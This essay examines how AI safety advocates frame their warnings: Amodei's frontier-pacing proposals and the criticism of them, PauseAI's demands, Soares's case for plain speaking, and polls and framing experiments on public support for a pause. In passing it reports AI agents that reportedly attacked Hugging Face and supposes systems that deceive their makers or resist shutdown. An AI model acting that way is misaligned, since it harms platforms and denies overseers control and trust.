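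Amodei has tried harder to separate himself from others who warn about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he urged readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He argued that sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable by using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and by demanding extreme action without enough evidence. He asked for limited rules until stronger evidence of danger appeared.

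Sensational language probably did put some people off, but Amodei gives little evidence that it caused the political backlash. Companies and investors who stood to lose money from regulation had reason to oppose it whatever tone advocates used. Amodei takes the risk of human extinction seriously, so when he criticizes "doomerism" he is objecting to other people's certainty and tone. But a legislator who hears the head of Anthropic condemn doomerism could easily conclude that he thinks the danger is imaginary.

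Eight months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the evidence had become much stronger. He pointed to how quickly AI was helping to build better AI, and to the OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. He called for outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination. Under his proposal, companies would continue training models, but more slowly.

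He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. His argument is reasonable for technical research but less convincing for politics, since governments could have used the extra time to write laws.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for American legislation in November, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic will try a smaller version by itself, the voluntary 14-day wait, which he calls a "first small step" and an experiment. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states might build AI first, that its benefits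 are great, and that people can build it safely.

### Whom does the message reach?

A pro-technology message answers the accusation that safety advocates oppose technology, and it lets engineers and officials support caution without disowning their work. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) recommends pacing to people who want faster progress. The paper's slogan, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that rushing causes mistakes that lose more time than rushing saves. A serious AI accident could also bring the sweeping restrictions that accelerationists fear, so they have their own reasons to want fewer accidents.

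Some signs suggest that this approach can reach people in power. According to Amodei, a White House agreement on superintelligence recommended steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. Investors didn't seem frightened either, as Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a delay to its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But the agreement also followed a summer of alarming incidents, and one day's share price can move for many reasons, so we can't tell from either how much the optimistic language contributed.

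A pro-technology message hasn't stopped the name-calling. Amodei complains that people accuse Anthropic of "doomerism" whenever it warns about risks or supports regulation. His September essay began with cures for disease and the death of his father, and within days Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Talking about medical benefits won't win over the fiercest opponents, but they may not be the people worth persuading. An undecided engineer who dislikes the word "doomer" might still find Amodei's opening reassuring.

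Some allies think reassurance is the problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that he feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and the promise that everything will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it and needs it to justify Anthropic's strategy. That strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the strategy justifies the speedup.

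Amodei could fairly reply that he went into AI because he wanted to cure diseases, and that leaving out the benefits would mislead readers about the choice they face. That is a reason to mention the benefits, but it doesn't support his further claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". That claim is a prediction, not a way of framing the same warning, and if it is wrong, policies that depend on it may be far too weak.

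### Has the demand become too small?

In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. Anthropic's promised wait would add much less time than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the group expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, but even the longer delays are well under a year.

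Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects this figure is slightly too low. Other research continues while the training run waits, so the field as a whole isn't delayed by six weeks.

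The group still likes waiting periods and supports several of Amodei's other proposals. Its main complaint is that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. It therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Under its plan, if China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

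Häggström is much angrier. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 when he needed to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that 85 would have been a better figure than 50. If AI needs six more generations of models to escape human control, he says, six waits of 14 days would delay that by only 84 days, and even this assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

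Amodei's defenders can point out that a company which waits alone may hand the lead to less careful competitors. A law would avoid that problem, and a successful small experiment could make a law easier to pass. Häggström rejects competition as an excuse and argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. He supports "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), in which companies and their employees would stop first and then explain why. One company's exit might shock governments into acting, or its rivals might carry on with one fewer safety-minded competitor.

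Another problem with modest demands is that if lawmakers are slow, an advocate who waits for strong evidence before asking for strong laws may get them too late. Before Amodei called for pacing, Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that his January plan asked for transparency first and binding rules later, even though he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that is very slow to act.

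An advocate can adopt a pro-technology outlook without asking for less. Yudkowsky and Soares praise nuclear power and also want a worldwide halt to AI development. Buterin celebrates open-source vaccines and wants the world to be able to shut down at least nine-tenths of its computing capacity. Anthropic's small demands therefore don't follow from its enthusiasm for technology. The two often go together at an AI company because it has products to sell and believes it can build them safely.

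### Is the pro-technology outlook itself the problem?

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks AI safety advocates already share too much with accelerationists. Torres and Timnit Gebru trace both groups to overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym that covers transhumanism and effective altruism, among others. Many people in these movements hope that advanced technology will let humans or their successors transcend biology and spread through space. Torres thinks "doomers" and accelerationists mostly disagree about how dangerous it is to pursue this future, and that the future itself deserves much more suspicion.

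A pro-technology message fits some advocates well, as many of them do want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. But a message that dwells on a glorious future can leave out people who never asked for it, and it could make existing harms, such as job losses, look like a temporary inconvenience on the way there.

But shared origins don't make a warning false. A person can have no interest in space colonies, cryonics or living forever and still object when a company risks killing everyone. That is one reason advocates should be careful about tying the warning to a particular vision of the future. Air filters and better vaccines are safer examples for a pro-technology message, because people who disagree about almost everything else can want them.

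## Does a blunt warning or a call to pause put the public off?

Some AI safety advocates don't try to sound reassuring. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*, and the group's name states its demand. The name is harder to dilute than "AI safety" or "alignment" because a company that keeps training bigger models can't plausibly call its work a pause.

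### What PauseAI wants

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) demanded a pause on training any AI more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Four months later, PauseAI (2025) dropped the reference to GPT-4 and asked for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". It wants the United States to act immediately, because nearly all the leading companies are there, but it doesn't expect any country or company to keep up a pause alone for long. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* therefore aims for an international treaty, like the ones that banned blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

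If chips kept getting cheaper and faster at their past rate during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. Developers who all resumed at once could then make a sudden and dangerous leap. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* acknowledges this risk and argues that the pause should also cover the relevant hardware improvements.

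Other groups want a halt with no planned end. Stop AI, a smaller protest group, demands a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that combines a pause with a ban. According to Common Dreams, it would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban outright any superintelligence that could resist being shut down. Yudkowsky has long thought short pauses are inadequate. He wrote in TIME in March 2023 that he had not signed the open letter for a six-month pause because it was "asking for too little".

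"Decel" is a rude but fairly accurate word for PauseAI's policy on AI. "Doomer" fits less well. In a flyer, PauseAI argues for precaution without predicting disaster. It admits that experts disagree about the danger, calls the movement's approach "level-headed" in the face of uncertainty, and argues that ignoring such a serious warning from so many experts would be "stunningly reckless".

### Soares's case for courage

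Soares made the best-known argument for plain speaking in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker. They are more likely to take extinction seriously if the speaker treats it as a sensible concern, and they learn to treat the belief as embarrassing if the speaker is obviously embarrassed or hides it behind a smaller worry. Soares particularly wants people who work on AI policy to say what they believe.

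His evidence is mostly personal experience, and people who agree to discuss superintelligence with him are probably more open to the idea than most. He also compares only a confident warning with an apologetic one, whereas most researchers compare topics, such as extinction and unemployment. A survey in which voters care more about jobs than extinction therefore doesn't refute him.

Some advocates would go further and stigmatize AI developers. They believe that most people already worry about AI and only need to discover that they are the majority. Others reply that the public relies on experts to judge whether a danger is real. Those experts were climate scientists for global warming and doctors for smoking, but the experts on AI include many of the people building it. The 2023 extinction statement impressed people because leading scientists and company heads had signed it, and a movement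 that vilifies them may lose their help.

This is a good reason to keep insiders like Coxon and Hubinger as allies. It is a weaker reason to protect chief executives, whom the public already distrusts. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In any case, an advocate can say that AI might kill everyone without calling the people who build it evil.

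Violent language does advocates more harm than a blunt warning or a call to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes both episodes and notes that PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

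### Do people want AI stopped or slowed?

Most Americans take seriously the idea that AI could threaten humanity. In a late September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Advocates who talk only about rogue AI therefore leave out the danger that worries more people.

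The same poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

A pause does much better when pollsters ask about it separately. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause and nearly three-quarters supported slow, regulated development, so many people evidently agreed with both. A year later, Common Dreams reported on a survey of over 1,300 likely voters by the progressive pollster Data for Progress, in which more than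 two-thirds backed the Sanders and Casar proposal. That question combined a conditional pause with a ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't show how popular either is alone.

The gap between 30 percent and roughly two-thirds doesn't isolate the effect of wording, since the surveys also differed in date and sample. But the likeliest explanation is that most people will accept a pause if an advocate proposes one, while only a minority prefer it when they can choose a slowdown instead.

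Opposition to superintelligence is also fairly broad. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another Bryson Gillette survey, of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. The survey defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

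The share of people who say AI is moving too fast depends a lot on the answer options. In Blue Rose Research (2026), an online survey of 6,594 people in March, 57 percent said AI was moving too fast, 26 percent said the pace was right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 15 percent weren't sure. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll published in October in which 64 percent said too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. The seven-point difference is weak evidence that September's alarming news changed people's minds, because the October results include almost no undecided people. Excluding undecided people from the March survey raises its "too fast" share to 67 percent. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported in mid-September that half of voters in a different poll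 said AI was moving too fast.

The way a question mentions China can change the result much more. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage potential risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Only 43 percent chose limited regulation, while 33 percent chose strict rules and 23 percent weren't sure. Both questions mentioned China, but the second presented losing to China as a possible result of caution. Advocates will face that version of the question in any real debate, so the 80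 percent figure probably exaggerates how firm their support is.

Majorities are even larger in polls that mention no drawback to caution. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, 76 percent prioritized safety and 12 percent innovation. Even among Republicans, 73 percent chose safety, a day or two after Trump had called the danger a hoax. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute favors oversight, and few people would refuse an off switch if they were told of no drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll did mention one, asking whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent still said yes.

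These majorities want AI development to slow down, but they don't have the general hostility to technology that the label "decel" implies. In the same survey where most people said AI was moving too fast, Blue Rose found 44 percent optimistic about its future and 41 percent pessimistic. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans in July whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, 49.5 percent disagreed.

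### Support without urgency

People can agree with a warning without voting on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine-tenths of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, left AI out of their top two. Advocates had already persuaded these people that the danger was real, but that made little difference to what they wanted from politicians.

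In March, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance but found it rising faster than any other. The survey predates the summer break-ins and Coxon's resignation, so AI may rank higher now. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of using leading questions to find out which messages would help Democrats. This is a strong reason to distrust the survey's campaign message tests, but a much weaker one to distrust its plain questions about pace or its ranking of issues.

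### Extinction, jobs and children

Polls measure what people already think. Framing experiments are better evidence on whether a message changes their minds, because researchers randomly assign the wording each person sees.

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Different groups read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms (such as bias), or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater worry in every case. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes called the extinction warning "sci-fi doom" when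 she announced the result, so she was hardly promoting the warning herself.

This is encouraging for people who want to speak plainly, but the experiments didn't measure what participants thought of the person giving the warning. A participant could have become more worried about AI and still found that person strange.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) share the worry about extinction but doubt that it can mobilize the public. They expect people to resist reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly AI could improve, and ignore dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They think a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may attract attention but then lead people to dismiss it.

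A survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025 compared 18 messages of similar length, three each on children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. A typical person saw each message about three times, alongside different ones. Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Extinction ranked last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. The weapons messages, which were the closest the test came to a national security appeal, were most popular among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

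The method is good at ranking messages but poor at showing whether any of them works, because people had to pick a most and a least compelling message even if all four persuaded them or none did. Every group saw a message, so the test can't show whether the extinction messages made people more or less willing to act than no message would have. It also had no pro-innovation theme, so it can't show whether Amodei's hopeful openings work better than Soares's bluntness. Even the winning theme, jobs, had a weakness, since people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often thought protecting their own was a private responsibility, which gave them little reason to contact a politician.

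The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because a headline about extinction can make people more worried even if they find a warning about their children more compelling. Neither study resembles a campaign, in which a voter who hears an extinction warning will soon hear someone mock it and may later read about an AI breaking into a computer system. One exposure in an online survey can't show which of these will matter most after a year.

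Some advocates have already concluded that they should talk about what worries people most. Sherman told Transformer that extinction was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a coalition of people worried about jobs, children and data centers will probably get laws on those issues, and that those laws could leave out extinction altogether. Alex McCoy of Humans First, who supports the broader approach, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that whoever organizes voters will shape the result.

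Leicht's objection seems right about policies that do nothing to restrain powerful AI, such as a rule limiting children's use of chatbots. It has less force against policies that serve both purposes, such as independent testing before release, which could protect teenagers and also catch a system that deceives its makers. Advocates can honestly begin with a listener's concern about work or children if they also say they fear something worse. If they hide the larger fear, they behave much as their critics describe, and Soares's warning about seeming ashamed fully applies to them.

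### Tests of names

In one study from Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, about 1,400 US adults said how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to various causes. Roughly half saw AI risk described as "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The others read about preventing threats from advanced AI "which could threaten the extinction of humanity". Across the causes, people generally liked the stronger wordings less, although they made no apparent difference for pandemics. Several words changed at once, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people disliked the word "extinction" or something else about the descriptions.

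Another study split about 2,100 US adults into three groups. One saw only the name of each idea, one saw only its description, and one saw both. Most names did worse without a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer. An unfamiliar name seems to leave people indifferent more often than it offends them, and a sentence of explanation usually helps more than a better name. Whatever the wording, all the causes Rethink Priorities tested tended to appeal most to Democrats and least to Republicans, which matters while a Republican holds the White House.

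In a third study, about 1,200 British adults saw names with descriptions and rated them from 1 ("Dislike a great deal") to 7 ("Like a great deal"). "AI safety" averaged 6.00. "Longtermism", the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, averaged 4.75, lower by about a fifth of the scale. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78 percent of people would rate AI safety higher than longtermism, where 50 percent would mean no overall preference.

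Everyone rated both ideas, so the uncertainty depends on how much the gap between the two ratings varied from person to person. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, an average of 1.25 with 78 percent of people above zero implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Dividing that by the square root of 1,200 gives a standard error of about 0.05 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.16 to 1.34 points. Adjusting the sample to match the British population would widen the interval somewhat, but the preference for AI safety would remain large.

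By contrast, "global catastrophic risk reduction" averaged 5.95, only 0.05 points below AI safety, and just 51 percent of people would be expected to prefer AI safety. If the answers varied by a similar amount, the interval for that gap runs from about −0.04 to 0.14, which includes zero. Britons liked the two about equally, so an organization would gain nothing measurable by switching from one to the other. Participants also read descriptions, so even the large gap between AI safety and longtermism may reflect the idea of longtermism more than its name.

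Rethink Priorities didn't test "doomer" or "decel". A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to "an AI safety researcher" for one and "an AI doomer" for the other. If the second group agreed less, the difference would measure how much damage the label does. Researchers would need to repeat the test with engineers and congressional staff, because people in Silicon Valley and Washington use "decel" to decide whom they can ignore, while many voters have never heard the word.

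### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterm elections were a less controlled test. Transformer judged afterward that groups campaigning for AI safety had done well and the AI industry's groups had done poorly, though it thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. At the least, supporting AI safety didn't make candidates unelectable.

The results can't isolate the effect of wording. A candidate backed by a safety group may have won because Democrats were winning almost everywhere, and campaign groups usually choose candidates who already have a good chance. AI doesn't explain the Democratic victory very well either. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue, and in October Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

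Campaign spending also makes it harder to tell whether blunt warnings win votes. *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (Janssen, 2026) describes heavy spending by rival political groups from the tech industry, so voters in contested races heard several messages about AI at once. A group founded out of fear of extinction can also buy advertisements about electricity bills. Measuring the effect of blunt warnings would require randomly assigning different messages to similar districts and comparing the results.
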